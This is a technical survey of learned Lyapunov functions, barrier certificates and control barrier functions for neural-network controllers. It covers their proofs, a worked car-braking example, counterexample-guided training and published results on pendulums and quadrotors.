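# Learned barrier and Lyapunov certificates for neural controllers: safety proofs without a time limit

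## What a certificate proves and why it has no time limit

In control theory, a certificate is a function that proves how a machine will behave under its controller. A Lyapunov function proves that the machine settles at a chosen target, and a barrier certificate proves that it never enters a set of unsafe states. Engineers have long derived these functions by hand, which takes intuition and some luck, or searched for them among polynomials. Since about 2019, researchers have also trained them as neural networks, often together with a second network that acts as the controller. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys the early results, including stable walking, quadrotor flight through propeller turbulence and collision-free control of more than 1,000 agents at once.

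The advantage of a certificate over testing is that it covers every starting state in a region, for as long as the system runs. A test covers only one situation, and most physical systems have infinitely many, so no finite set of tests can show that such a system is safe, as Platzer (2012) argues in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*.

In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace the idea behind these certificates to the 1940s, when the mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the condition under which a moving point can never leave a set. Mathematicians rediscovered his condition around 1970. Engineers arrived at it again in the 2000s, calling it a barrier certificate, and then extended it to systems whose controller has yet to be chosen.

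### State, controller and closed loop

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines what the system does next. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the state of a car on a race track with five numbers: two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate. The inputs are the quantities a driver or computer can change directly, here the forward and angular accelerations, each within fixed limits.

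The dynamics determine how the state x changes under the input u. In continuous time they give the state's rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, u), and in discrete time they give the next state, x₊ = f(x, u). A controller π picks the input from the state, u = π(x). When π is a neural network, it takes in the state and outputs the command to the motors or brakes.

Once the controller π chooses the input, the dynamics become dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), called the closed-loop system. Each starting state then has exactly one future, called its trajectory, if f and π are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state changes their output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Networks with the usual activation functions have this property.

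A safety question also needs a set X₀ of possible starting states and a set Xᵤ of unsafe states. The system is safe if no trajectory from X₀ ever enters Xᵤ.

### Following the states forward, or finding a set they cannot leave

One way to check safety is to compute where the system can go. Set-based reachability analysis starts with the whole of X₀ and applies the dynamics step by step. The exact set soon becomes awkward to compute with, so the software encloses it in a simpler shape, such as a box or a polytope, and applies the next step to that enclosure. If no enclosure touches Xᵤ during the first ten seconds, the system is safe for those ten seconds.

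The enclosures tend to grow faster than the sets they contain. For example, if a system rotates the plane by 45 degrees at each step and starts from a square, the upright box that holds the rotated square must be √2 times as wide, and each later step multiplies the width by √2 again. After twenty steps, the computed set is 1,024 times as wide as the true one, which has stayed the same size. Wang and colleagues mention this "wrapping effect" as one source of error that builds up over the horizon. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, finds that NNV and Verisig 2.0, two tools that follow a neural controller and its physical system together, are limited to finite time horizons for this reason.

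For the rotating plane there is a better argument, which uses a disc around the centre that contains the starting square. Rotation keeps every point at the same distance from the centre, so a point in the disc is still in the disc after each step. A system that starts in the square therefore stays in the disc for any number of steps. The disc is a forward invariant set, which means that the closed-loop system never leaves it once inside.

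In discrete time, the proof is ordinary induction. Suppose a set S contains X₀ and no unsafe states, and that from every state in S the next state is also in S. The system is in S at step 0. If it is in S at step k, it is in S at step k + 1. So it is in S at every step and never enters Xᵤ. No error accumulates, because the proof doesn't require computing the state at step k. Program verifiers reason about loops in the same way, and Platzer's logic for systems that mix software with physics includes induction as an axiom.

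Continuous time has no next step, so the proof examines the boundary of the set instead. A trajectory is an unbroken curve and cannot leave the set without crossing that boundary. Suppose the set contains all states where some smooth function h is at least zero. Nagumo's theorem, in the form that Ames and colleagues give, holds that the set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary state, meaning that the motion there points inward or along the boundary. The theorem also requires the gradient of h, its direction of steepest increase, to be nonzero on the boundary. Without this condition, the inequality can hold even though trajectories leave the set. For example, if a point moves steadily to the right with dx/dt = 1, and h = −x³, then the set is x ≤ 0. At the boundary x = 0, the gradient of h is zero, so dh/dt = −3x² is also zero and satisfies the inequality, but the point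 still crosses into x > 0.

### The three kinds of certificate

Both arguments depend on a set, which a certificate defines with a function. The exact conditions depend on the property to be proved and on whether time is discrete or continuous. In the table, D is the region of states under study, x* is the target, and x₊ is the next state.

| Certificate | Continuous time | Discrete time |
|---|---|---|
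| Lyapunov function V | V(x*) = 0; at every other x in D, V(x) > 0 and dV/dt < 0 | V(x*) = 0; at every other x in D, V(x) > 0 and V(x₊) < V(x) |
| Barrier certificate B | B ≤ 0 on X₀; B > 0 on Xᵤ; dB/dt < 0 wherever B = 0 | B ≤ 0 on X₀; B > 0 on Xᵤ; B(x₊) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) ≤ 0 |
| Control barrier function h | h < 0 on Xᵤ; wherever h(x) ≥ 0, some allowed input gives dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)) | h < 0 on Xᵤ; wherever h(x) ≥ 0, some allowed input gives h(x₊) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) |

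The derivatives in the middle column can be computed without running the system. By the chain rule, dV/dt is the gradient of V multiplied by the velocity f(x, π(x)). This quantity, called the Lie derivative, depends only on the current state, so a claim about whole trajectories becomes a claim about individual states.

Dawson and colleagues suggest thinking of a Lyapunov function V as a generalized energy. A system that always loses energy must come to rest. More precisely, let c be a level for which the states with V ≤ c form a closed, bounded set inside D. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V cannot rise. V keeps falling but never drops below zero, so it approaches some limit. If that limit were a positive number p, the trajectory would stay among the states with V between p and c. These states form a closed, bounded set that excludes the target, so dV/dt stays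 below some fixed negative number −m there. V would then lose at least m every second and be negative after c/m seconds, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and since V is zero only at the target, the trajectory converges to the target. Every state with V ≤ c thus belongs to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges.

The discrete-time proof is the same, except that the state can jump. In one step it could move from the interior of the set to a point outside D, where V has not been checked, so the discrete version must also require that the next state x₊ lies in D.

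**Barrier certificates.** Here the controller is fixed, and B has to separate the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Suppose a trajectory from X₀ reached an unsafe state. B would be at most zero at the start and positive at the end, so there would be a last moment when B was zero, after which it stayed positive. B could not be falling at that moment. But the third condition in the table makes dB/dt negative wherever B is zero, so no such trajectory exists. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses these three conditions for continuous systems.

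In discrete time, the condition must hold throughout the set where B ≤ 0, not only at its boundary, because, as before, a step can jump over the boundary. The proof is then the induction already given. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a looser condition that assumes the bound on several consecutive states before requiring it on the next one, just as a proof by induction may use more than one earlier case.

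If a Lyapunov function V decreases everywhere except at the target, then B = V − c is a barrier certificate for every level c > 0 whose set {V ≤ c} contains X₀ and does not intersect Xᵤ. A barrier certificate does not always give a Lyapunov function, because it allows the system to move around inside its set forever without converging to the target.

A **control barrier function** h leaves the choice of controller open. It requires only that at each safe state some allowed input keeps h from falling too fast. In continuous time, this means dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is strictly increasing and zero at zero. The usual choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. Any Lipschitz controller that always picks an input meeting this condition keeps the system safe. With the usual α, dh/dt ≥ −γh while the system is in the safe set, so e^(γt)h(x(t)) never decreases, and h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt)h(x(0)). If h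 starts positive, it therefore stays positive for all time. If the system starts exactly on the boundary, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, and safety follows from Nagumo's theorem, which requires the gradient of h to be nonzero there.

*Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the discrete condition in the table, with η between 0 and 1. Applying the condition k times shows that h at step k is at least (1 − η)^k times its starting value, so h never becomes negative if it starts nonnegative.

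The condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h) lets a system approach the boundary of the safe set, but h can fall only at a rate that shrinks to zero at the boundary. Early versions used the simpler condition dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. Ames and colleagues object that h could then never decrease, so a system could never come closer to danger than it already is. Engineers use the condition with −α(h) as a safety filter. Another controller, perhaps a neural network, proposes an input, and the filter replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

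### A car in front of a wall

A car drives straight at a wall. Its state is the distance d to the wall and the speed v ≥ 0. Its input is the acceleration a, which is −b under full braking and cannot go lower. The dynamics are dd/dt = −v and dv/dt = a. States with d < 0 are unsafe.

The obvious candidate, h = d, fails for two reasons, which *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) identifies in essentially this system. The derivative of d is −v, which does not contain the input, so no choice of acceleration can affect the condition at that instant. The car also cannot always stay in the set d ≥ 0. One metre from the wall at 10 m/s, h is still positive, but a crash is certain.

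The remedy is to subtract the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2b)

Now dh/dt = −v − (v/b)a. Under full braking, a = −b and the two terms cancel, so dh/dt = 0. Since 0 ≥ −γh whenever h ≥ 0, an allowed input always exists, and h is a valid control barrier function. Its gradient is never zero, because ∂h/∂d = 1. A car that stays in the set h ≥ 0 never passes the wall, because h ≥ 0 implies d ≥ 0.

A car travelling at v = 10 m/s with a maximum braking deceleration of b = 5 m/s² needs 2 seconds to stop. In that time it covers 10 × 2 − ½ × 5 × 2² = 10 m, which equals v²/(2b). If the car starts braking exactly 10 m from the wall, h = 0 and it stops touching the wall. If it starts at 12 m, h = 2. After one second of full braking, its speed is 5 m/s and its distance from the wall is 4.5 m, so h = 4.5 − 25/10 is still 2. After two seconds, it stops 2 m from the wall. So h is the gap that would remain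 after an emergency stop from the car's current position and speed. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s only 8 m from the wall, h = −2, and it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s even under full braking.

We can use the same function to see how a filter would limit a less cautious controller. Solving the inequality for the acceleration gives a ≤ b(γh/v − 1). With γ = 1 per second and the car at 10 m/s, the limits are as follows.

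| Distance to wall | h | Largest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 (coasting) |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

Had the condition been dh/dt ≥ 0, the car would have had to brake fully whenever it moved, at any distance.

Platzer proves that full braking keeps a car with nonnegative speed v behind a stoplight if and only if v² ≤ 2bd, where b is the braking deceleration and d is the distance to the light. This is the condition h ≥ 0 in different notation. The car can therefore check whether full braking will keep it behind the light at every future moment using only its current speed and distance, which it can measure. The "only if" means that no larger set of states would work, because even full braking fails from any state outside this one.

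A proof in continuous time, however, does not carry over unchanged to a computer that chooses actions only at intervals. If the computer chooses an acceleration A and cannot choose again for a time ε, the car must still be able to stop after accelerating for that whole interval. Platzer's test for whether the car may accelerate becomes 2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv). For A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the required distance grows from 10 m to about 11.4 m.

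### Every safe system has a certificate, which helps less than it sounds

The converse question is whether every safe system has a certificate. If the certificate is a set, the answer is yes. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, takes the set of all states that the system can ever reach from X₀. This set contains X₀, and it contains no unsafe state because the system is safe. The system never leaves the set, because any state it reaches from a reachable state is also reachable. In discrete time, the function that is 0 on this set and 1 elsewhere meets all the conditions for a barrier certificate, and Alavi and colleagues state that a system is safe if and only if a certificate exists.

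This certificate only restates the answer, because writing it down requires already knowing every state the system can reach in unlimited time.

The continuous-time conditions require a smooth function, and some safe systems have none that meets them. Consider a system that never moves, with 0 as its starting state and 1 as the unsafe one. It is safe, but any continuous B that is at most zero at 0 and positive at 1 must be zero somewhere in between, and there dB/dt is 0, not negative. No certificate with the strict inequality exists. This system's safety is fragile, because the slightest drift to the right would eventually take it to 1. Ratschan proves that such fragility is the main obstacle. A smooth barrier certificate exists if the system stays safe even when its velocity is always off by up to some small ε, the permitted states form a bounded region, and X₀ and Xᵤ do not touch. *Converse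 Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) adds that robustly safe systems have a barrier certificate in the form of a Lyapunov function. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) shows that, without robustness, safe systems may lack a barrier function with the properties that the literature usually assumes. Functions that also change with time do characterize safety exactly, but *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) describes them as hard to construct.

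Ratschan's second theorem shows that, under the same kind of robustness, the states that a slightly disturbed copy of the system can reach in some finite time, extended a little further, already form an invariant set. A reachability tool can therefore also prove safety for all time, by detecting that its set has stopped growing. The theorem doesn't specify in advance how long that takes, and the tool's own enclosure errors may keep the set growing indefinitely.

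None of these results gives a practical method for finding a certificate. Ames and colleagues prove that if some controller can keep a system inside a bounded set with a well-behaved boundary, then the function that describes the set is a control barrier function on it, so the hard part is finding the set. For the car, the set followed from Newtonian mechanics. For general nonlinear systems, the standard numerical method solves a partial differential equation on a grid, and at 100 points per variable, a five-variable system needs ten billion grid points. Chen and colleagues put the usual limit at four state variables, though Wang and colleagues compute such a set for their five-variable racing car. There is also a theoretical limit. Platzer notes that even for very simple classes of systems that mix continuous motion with switching, no algorithm is sure to confirm every safe case, and none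 is sure to detect every unsafe one. A failed search for a certificate is therefore not evidence that a system is unsafe.

Neural networks provide a flexible family of functions in which to search for a certificate. *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* (Jimenez Rodriguez, 2026) describes the approach as sampling states and penalizing the network wherever it violates the pointwise conditions.

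### What every such proof assumes

The proofs above are short, and everything hard about the real world sits in their premises.

The proof requires an accurate model of the dynamics, f, because each condition multiplies the gradient of the certificate by f. An error in f therefore changes the inequality. For the car, the inequality fails if the brakes are weaker than the b in the formula. A neural network certificate depends on f in the same way. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) starts from a certificate that is valid in a nominal environment and has to repair it when the environment changes. Random disturbances change the claim itself, usually to a probabilistic one.

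The state x has to be known because the controller and the certificate both take it as their argument. Dawson and colleagues assume in their basic theory that the system can observe it fully. If a sensor reads 10 m when the wall is 9 m away, the computed h can be 0 even though the car will hit the wall at about 3 m/s.

The condition must hold at every state in the region specified by the theorem. A network that satisfies it at a million sampled points may still violate it between two of them, and a single violation on the boundary could allow the system to escape. Wang and colleagues warn that "certificate" has a different meaning here than in the theory of computation, where a certificate is easy to check. Proving that the condition holds over a continuum of states can be harder than finding a candidate certificate.

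The certificate proves safety only if the system starts inside the set, because that is the first step of the induction. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) states that no controller can guarantee safety from a state that already violates the constraint. In practice, somebody has to make sure that the controller takes over inside the set, at 12 m and not at 8 m.

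The proof holds only if the controller can apply the inputs it relies on. Chen and colleagues criticize designs that treat velocity as an input the controller can set at will, which amounts to assuming unlimited force. With speed as the input and h = d, where d is the distance to the wall, the condition is v ≤ γd, which always has a solution on paper. But if γ = 1 per second, a car moving at 10 m/s and 5 m from the wall would have to slow to 5 m/s instantly to satisfy it.

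The proof excludes only the states that designers put in the unsafe set Xᵤ, and the mathematics provides no way to check that they chose the right set. If Xᵤ includes only collisions with the wall, the car can hit a pedestrian standing 5 m in front of the wall while h stays above zero.

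## Training a Lyapunov function together with its controller

A Lyapunov function has to satisfy its inequalities at every state in a region, but a neural network learns by lowering a single number. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, get such a number by sampling states and adding up how badly a candidate violates the conditions there. With the target at the origin and N sampled states x₁, …, x_N, their loss is

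L = V(0)² + (1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, dV/dt(xᵢ))]

Each loss term is zero where its condition holds and grows with the violation. The Lie derivative dV/dt depends on both V and the controller u, so gradient descent can remove a violation by reshaping V or by changing the input at that state. Training the two together is useful because no V can certify convergence from a state where the controller fails to bring the system to equilibrium.

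A true Lyapunov function has zero loss, but other functions can too, because violations may lie between the samples. Even the useless function V = 0 has zero loss, since max(0, 0) = 0. Later losses therefore include a margin. For discrete time, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) penalizes max(0, V(x₊) − V(x) + δ). With a positive δ, this term is zero only if V falls by at least δ in one step.

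### Building the easy conditions into the network

Two of the conditions, V(x*) = 0 and V > 0 elsewhere, do not involve the dynamics, so a designer can build them into the formula for V. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

Here φ is an ordinary network, R is a square matrix of trainable numbers, I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive constant, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. At x = x* both terms are zero. At any other state the first term is at least zero, and the second is positive because the matrix εI + RᵀR cannot map a nonzero vector z to zero, since zᵀ(εI + RᵀR)z = ε|z|² + |Rz|² > 0. V therefore meets both conditions whatever the weights are, and training only has to make V decrease.

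The absolute value bars keep the network term from going negative. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) had left them out. Its φ is piecewise linear, so near the target φ(x) − φ(x*) is usually a tilted plane, negative on one side. The second term has to outweigh it there, and a solver has to check that it does.

Other designs constrain the shape of V further. Ledesma Martin and Pauli test a network whose output always lies between ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖² for chosen constants μ and ν. A level set of such a V can be at most ν/μ times as far from the target in one direction as in another, so a ratio near 1 forces nearly round regions. *PolarNet* (2026) introduces an architecture with only one critical point (a state where the gradient of V is zero). At any other critical point, dV/dt would be zero whatever the controller did, so V would not strictly decrease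 there.

The controller needs a similar constraint. Let u* be the input that holds the system at the target. Yang and colleagues set

π(x) = clamp(φ_π(x) − φ_π(x*) + u*, u_lo, u_up)

where φ_π is a network and the clamp cuts its output off at the actuator limits. At x* this controller outputs exactly u*. With any other input the system would drift away from the target and V would have to rise from zero, so no Lyapunov function could exist. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found this mistake in the code that Chang and colleagues had released. Their controller for a vehicle following a circular path steers straight ahead at the target, where staying on the circle takes a constant turn. A solver can miss such an error, because it usually skips a small ball around the target.

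### The counterexample loop

Since samples alone prove nothing, Chang and colleagues alternate between training and searching:

1. Start with a linear controller from a standard method, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which is reliable only close to the target. V can start with random weights.
2. Train V and the controller on the current samples.
3. Ask a solver for a state in the domain, outside a small ball around the target, where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0.
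4. If the solver returns such a state, add it to the samples and go back to step 2. If it proves that none exists, stop.

If the loop stops with that proof, the conditions hold at every state in the domain outside the ball. But the loop may never stop, because the network may be too small to represent any valid V, and repairing one violation can create another elsewhere. Chang and colleagues use the solver dReal, which has a small numerical tolerance and can therefore return a state that only comes close to a violation. These false alarms can also keep the loop running, but they cannot make the final proof wrong.

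When Li and colleagues ran the loop without their preparatory training stage, it never produced a controller that passed any of their checks, either on a cart that balances a pole (four state variables) or on a planar quadrotor, a drone restricted to a vertical plane (six variables). They explain that without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them.

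Skipping a ball around the target also weakens the theorem. The solver skips it because V and its decrease both shrink to zero at the target, and the solver can't distinguish a small negative number from zero. For a pendulum, Chang and colleagues exclude a ball of radius 0.2. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also exclude a small neighbourhood, and note that such a proof can show that the system ends up near the target but not that it converges to it. Li and colleagues instead exclude a small level set {V ≤ c₁}, and prove that trajectories enter it in finite time and never leave. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, close the gap. They choose the quadratic part of V from the linearized dynamics, which lets them prove the decrease by hand in a ball that the solver can then safely skip.

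With the loop, Chang and colleagues obtained regions of attraction 300 to 600 percent larger than those of LQR. On the inverted pendulum, the Lyapunov conditions hold in a disc of radius 6, while a search among polynomials certified only an ellipse of about 1.75 by 1.2. The learned controllers were still almost always linear. For the two larger systems, a ducted-fan aircraft and a two-link robot, they relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver, so the guarantee there is weaker than the theorem's.

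### Exact solvers and cheap attacks

Dai and colleagues replaced the linear controller with a neural network and approximated the dynamics with another. They chose activation functions that make every network piecewise linear, so the violation of the Lyapunov conditions is also piecewise linear in the state. A mixed-integer optimizer can then find the exact maximum violation over a box of states, which gives either the worst counterexample in the box or a proof that there is none.

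Dai and colleagues tried two ways of learning from these counterexamples. One adds them to a growing data set, as in the loop above. The other keeps no data set and takes gradient steps to reduce the worst violation directly. On the pendulum, the growing data set was faster, taking 8.4 seconds compared with 224. On the planar quadrotor, both took about 1,000 seconds. On a full quadrotor with twelve state variables, the direct method took 65.7 hours, while the growing data set had not finished after five days. They suspect that the networks overfitted to the stored counterexamples, but they call the comparison inconclusive, and for the largest system it is based on three runs.

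In simulations from 10,000 random starting states, the neural controller brought the planar quadrotor to its target 9,996 times, compared with 8,078 for LQR. However, the proof applies only to the neural network that approximates the dynamics. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, this approximation was relatively poor, and V sometimes rose when Dai and colleagues simulated the original equations.

Yang and colleagues dropped the exact solver from training. To find violations, they start from many random states, move each one in the direction that increases the violation, and put it back in the box if it leaves. This search, known in machine learning as a projected gradient attack, needs only gradients, runs on thousands of states in parallel, and works with dynamics that are not piecewise linear. Any violation it finds is real, but it can miss violations, so Yang and colleagues run a verifier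 once, after training. They report that training on the counterexamples from this search was enough for verification to succeed.

Most recent work has followed them. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses the same attack for systems whose dynamics depend on changing parameters, searching over states and parameters at once. Ledesma Martin and Pauli attack every ten training epochs, then run a mixed-integer verifier and keep its counterexamples for all later rounds. In high dimensions, the attack can miss violations. On a twelve-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues often found new ones by attacking longer and from more starting points, even after prolonged training. A million simulated trajectories from the same region nevertheless all converged.

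### Why the earlier regions were smaller than necessary

A verifier needs an explicit region to check, such as a box B, but the stability guarantee applies to the set {V < ρ}, whose shape changes as V is trained. Chang, Dai and their colleagues therefore first proved that V decreases along trajectories throughout B. They then took the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside B, by setting ρ to the smallest value of V on the boundary of B.

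Yang and colleagues object that the first step requires too much. The Lyapunov function must decrease even in the corners of B, outside the region that will be certified, so the whole box must lie within the true region of attraction. On the planar quadrotor, this requirement made training impossible because the attack always found violations. The second step also leaves space in the box unused, since the certified set can only touch the box's edge.

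They add that the resulting set may not be invariant, because in discrete time the state can jump out of the box B to a point where V is low but nobody has checked its decrease. This is correct, but if the closed-loop map is continuous, such a jump can only start from a piece of {V < ρ} that is separate from the one around the target. The map sends the piece around the target to a connected set that still contains the target. To extend beyond the box, that set would have to cross the edge, where V is at least ρ, but V started below ρ and has only fallen. Separate pieces exist in the box only if V has more than one local minimum there. In continuous time the state cannot jump, so the problem does not arise for Chang and colleagues.

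The corrected method defines the region as S = {x in B : V(x) < ρ} and requires, for every x in B, that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x₊) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x₊ is in B

with κ a fixed number between 0 and 1. A state outside S satisfies the first part and needs no further check. From a state in S, the next state is still in B and has a lower V, so it is in S too. After k steps V is at most (1 − κ)^k times its starting value, which gives convergence at a known rate.

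Yang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a point in the plane that follows x₊ = x + 0.1u under the controller u = −x. Each step multiplies the state by 0.9 and V(x) = xᵀx by 0.81, which satisfies the condition for κ = 0.1. Points in the square B = [−1, 1]² stay in it, and V is at most 2 there, reached at the corners, so the certified region is the whole square for any ρ above 2. The two-step method can certify only the disc of radius 1, about 79 percent of the square's area. The loss grows quickly with dimension, and in the same example with six variables, the ball fills only 8 percent of the cube.

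Ledesma Martin and Pauli make a smaller repair. They keep the two steps but compute ρ from the lowest value of V on a whole band around the box, wide enough to contain every state the system can reach from the box in one step. The system then cannot jump out of the box, because it would land in the band, where V is too high. Afterwards they enlarge the box ring by ring without retraining.

For training, Yang and colleagues turn their condition into the violation

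max(0, min(max(0, V(x₊) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + c₀H(x₊), ρ − V(x)))

where H measures how far the next state lies outside B, and c₀ is a weight. The minimum switches the penalty off wherever V ≥ ρ. On its own, this loss would reward a V so steep that S shrinks to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore pick states they would like to have in the region and penalize V for exceeding ρ there. A further penalty on the size of the weights keeps the networks smooth enough to verify.

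### Controllers that cannot see the whole state

Yang and colleagues used the same method to produce what they describe as the first certified neural controllers with output feedback, where the controller receives sensor readings instead of the state. They train a third network, an observer, to estimate the state. At each step, the observer predicts the next state from the model and corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual and expected sensor readings. V then depends on both the state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. The proof allows the initial estimate to be wrong but assumes noiseless sensors.

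The first system is a pendulum whose controller receives only the angle, not the speed. Its motor can exert at most a third of the largest torque that gravity exerts, whereas earlier work allowed more than eight times that torque. Verification took 94 seconds. The second is a planar quadrotor that must hold its height using six lidar beams with a range of 5 metres. It has eight variables, including the errors, and verification took 8.9 hours.

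The certified region for this quadrotor is small. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports its volume as 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, which is less than a thousandth of one percent of the volume of its box, about 10⁻³. Volume exaggerates how small the region is, because in eight dimensions a smaller box with the region's volume would still be 23 percent as wide as the original in every direction. For the pendulum, the region fills about 27 percent of its box.

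### Aiming for the whole region of attraction

Lyapunov's inequalities have many solutions, and most of them certify only part of the region of attraction. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos base the loss on the size of the certified region. On a grid of states, they count a state only if the Lyapunov function V decreases at every grid state with an equal or lower value of V, and they train V to raise the count. They apply this to two-variable systems on a 50-by-50 grid. The same spacing in six variables would need more than 15 billion states.

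A theorem by Vladimir Zubov replaces the inequality with an equation whose solution identifies the region exactly. In the form that Li and colleagues train on, with the exponent set to 2, it is

dW/dt = −a(1 + W)(1 − W)‖x‖²

where a is a positive constant, W is zero at the target and lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, and W approaches 1 at its boundary. The region of attraction is then precisely the set where W < 1. The solution has a concrete meaning. Follow the trajectory from x, add up its squared distance from the target over all future time, multiply by a, and apply the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the system converges fast enough, the sum is finite and W is below 1. If it never converges, the sum is infinite and W is 1.

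The system dx/dt = −x + x³ converges to 0 if and only if it starts between −1 and 1. For a = 1, the solution is W = x²/(2 − x²), which is 0 at the target and reaches 1 exactly at x = ±1.

*LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to minimize the squared error in Zubov's equation and to match values of W computed from simulated trajectories. The network solves the equation only approximately, so a solver still has to prove that the learned function decreases along trajectories. *LyZNet* trains no controller, so its certificates can be compared directly with polynomial certificates on fixed systems. The table gives the share of the true region of attraction that each method certified.

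| System | Zubov-trained network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator, mild (μ = 1) | 94.78% | 94.10% |
| Van der Pol oscillator, stiffer (μ = 3) | 85.21% | 70.93% |
| Two-machine power system | 82.34% | 18.53% |

The advantage is largest for the power system, whose equations contain sines and are not polynomial.

Li and colleagues extend the idea to training the controller as well. They avoid long simulations by computing W at a state from a short stretch of trajectory and the network's own value of W at its end. Half of their training states come from inside the current estimate of the region and half from where W is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely land inside the region, since for the cart-pole the final region fills less than 1 percent of the training box. The box grows to include the states that converging trajectories pass through. A counterexample stage then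 removes the remaining violations.

Both stages were necessary. On the cart-pole, the Zubov stage alone gave controllers whose simulated trajectories always converged, but none passed formal verification. With the counterexample stage added, all five runs passed.

### Later results on the same systems

Shi and colleagues attribute the long verification times to training on counterexamples, which are single states. This removes violations but does not make the network easy to verify. They instead train on small boxes of states, lowering a guaranteed upper limit on the violation in each box. The table compares their results with those of Yang and colleagues, both for discrete time. The sizes are areas or volumes in each system's own units.

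| System | Region, Yang and colleagues | Region, Shi and colleagues | Verification time, Yang → Shi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 239 | 505 | 33 s → 1.8 s |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 18.3 | 20.8 | 39 s → 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, angle only | 6.26 | 12.23 | 94 s → 5.3 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 3.29 | 54.39 | 1.1 h → 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar only | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 h → 0.8 h |

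The shorter times depend on passing the boxes from training to the verifier. Without them, the lidar quadrotor was still unverified after twelve hours. The quadrotor's region grew 164-fold but fills only about 0.1 percent of the box.

Li and colleagues report far larger regions in continuous time, with formally verified areas of 2,947 for the pendulum, 122 for path tracking and 306 for the cart-pole. Part of the gain comes from letting the search box grow. Shi and colleagues search fixed boxes of area 576 for the pendulum and 36 for path tracking, so no controller could have reached these figures within them. Baseline results also vary between papers. Li and colleagues obtain an average of 71 over five runs for the method of Yang and colleagues on the strong-motor pendulum, against the 239 in the table.

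For the planar quadrotor, they report an average region of 6.6 million, about 150,000 times what they obtain with the method of Shi and colleagues, but only gradient attacks and simulations support this figure. They proved only that the aircraft never leaves the smaller set where V ≤ 0.2, and that proof took 58 hours. Among these methods, the largest planar quadrotor region with a proof of convergence is still the 54.39 that Shi and colleagues verified in 49 seconds.

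## Training a barrier function when the actuators are limited

Researchers train barrier functions from samples much as they train Lyapunov functions. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained a controller network and a barrier network together on states from the starting set, the unsafe set and the surrounding domain. They penalized each violated condition and had a solver check the result. Their barrier certifies one controller, whereas a control barrier function h has to work with whatever controller the safety filter supervises. At every state where h ≥ 0, some allowed input must therefore keep h from falling too fast.

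Most functions h that are negative on the unsafe states fail as barrier functions when inputs are limited, as they are for real brakes and motors. Most robots have dynamics of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, so dh/dt is linear in the input u. Without limits, a large enough u could make dh/dt as large as necessary wherever u affects it at all, and almost any such h would work.

### States that look safe but are doomed

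The car from the first section, 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s with brakes limited to 5 m/s², is bound to crash. It has not hit anything yet, so a network trained to distinguish collisions from free road would classify its state as safe. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes more generally that the constraint set in a problem specification is usually not one the system can stay in.

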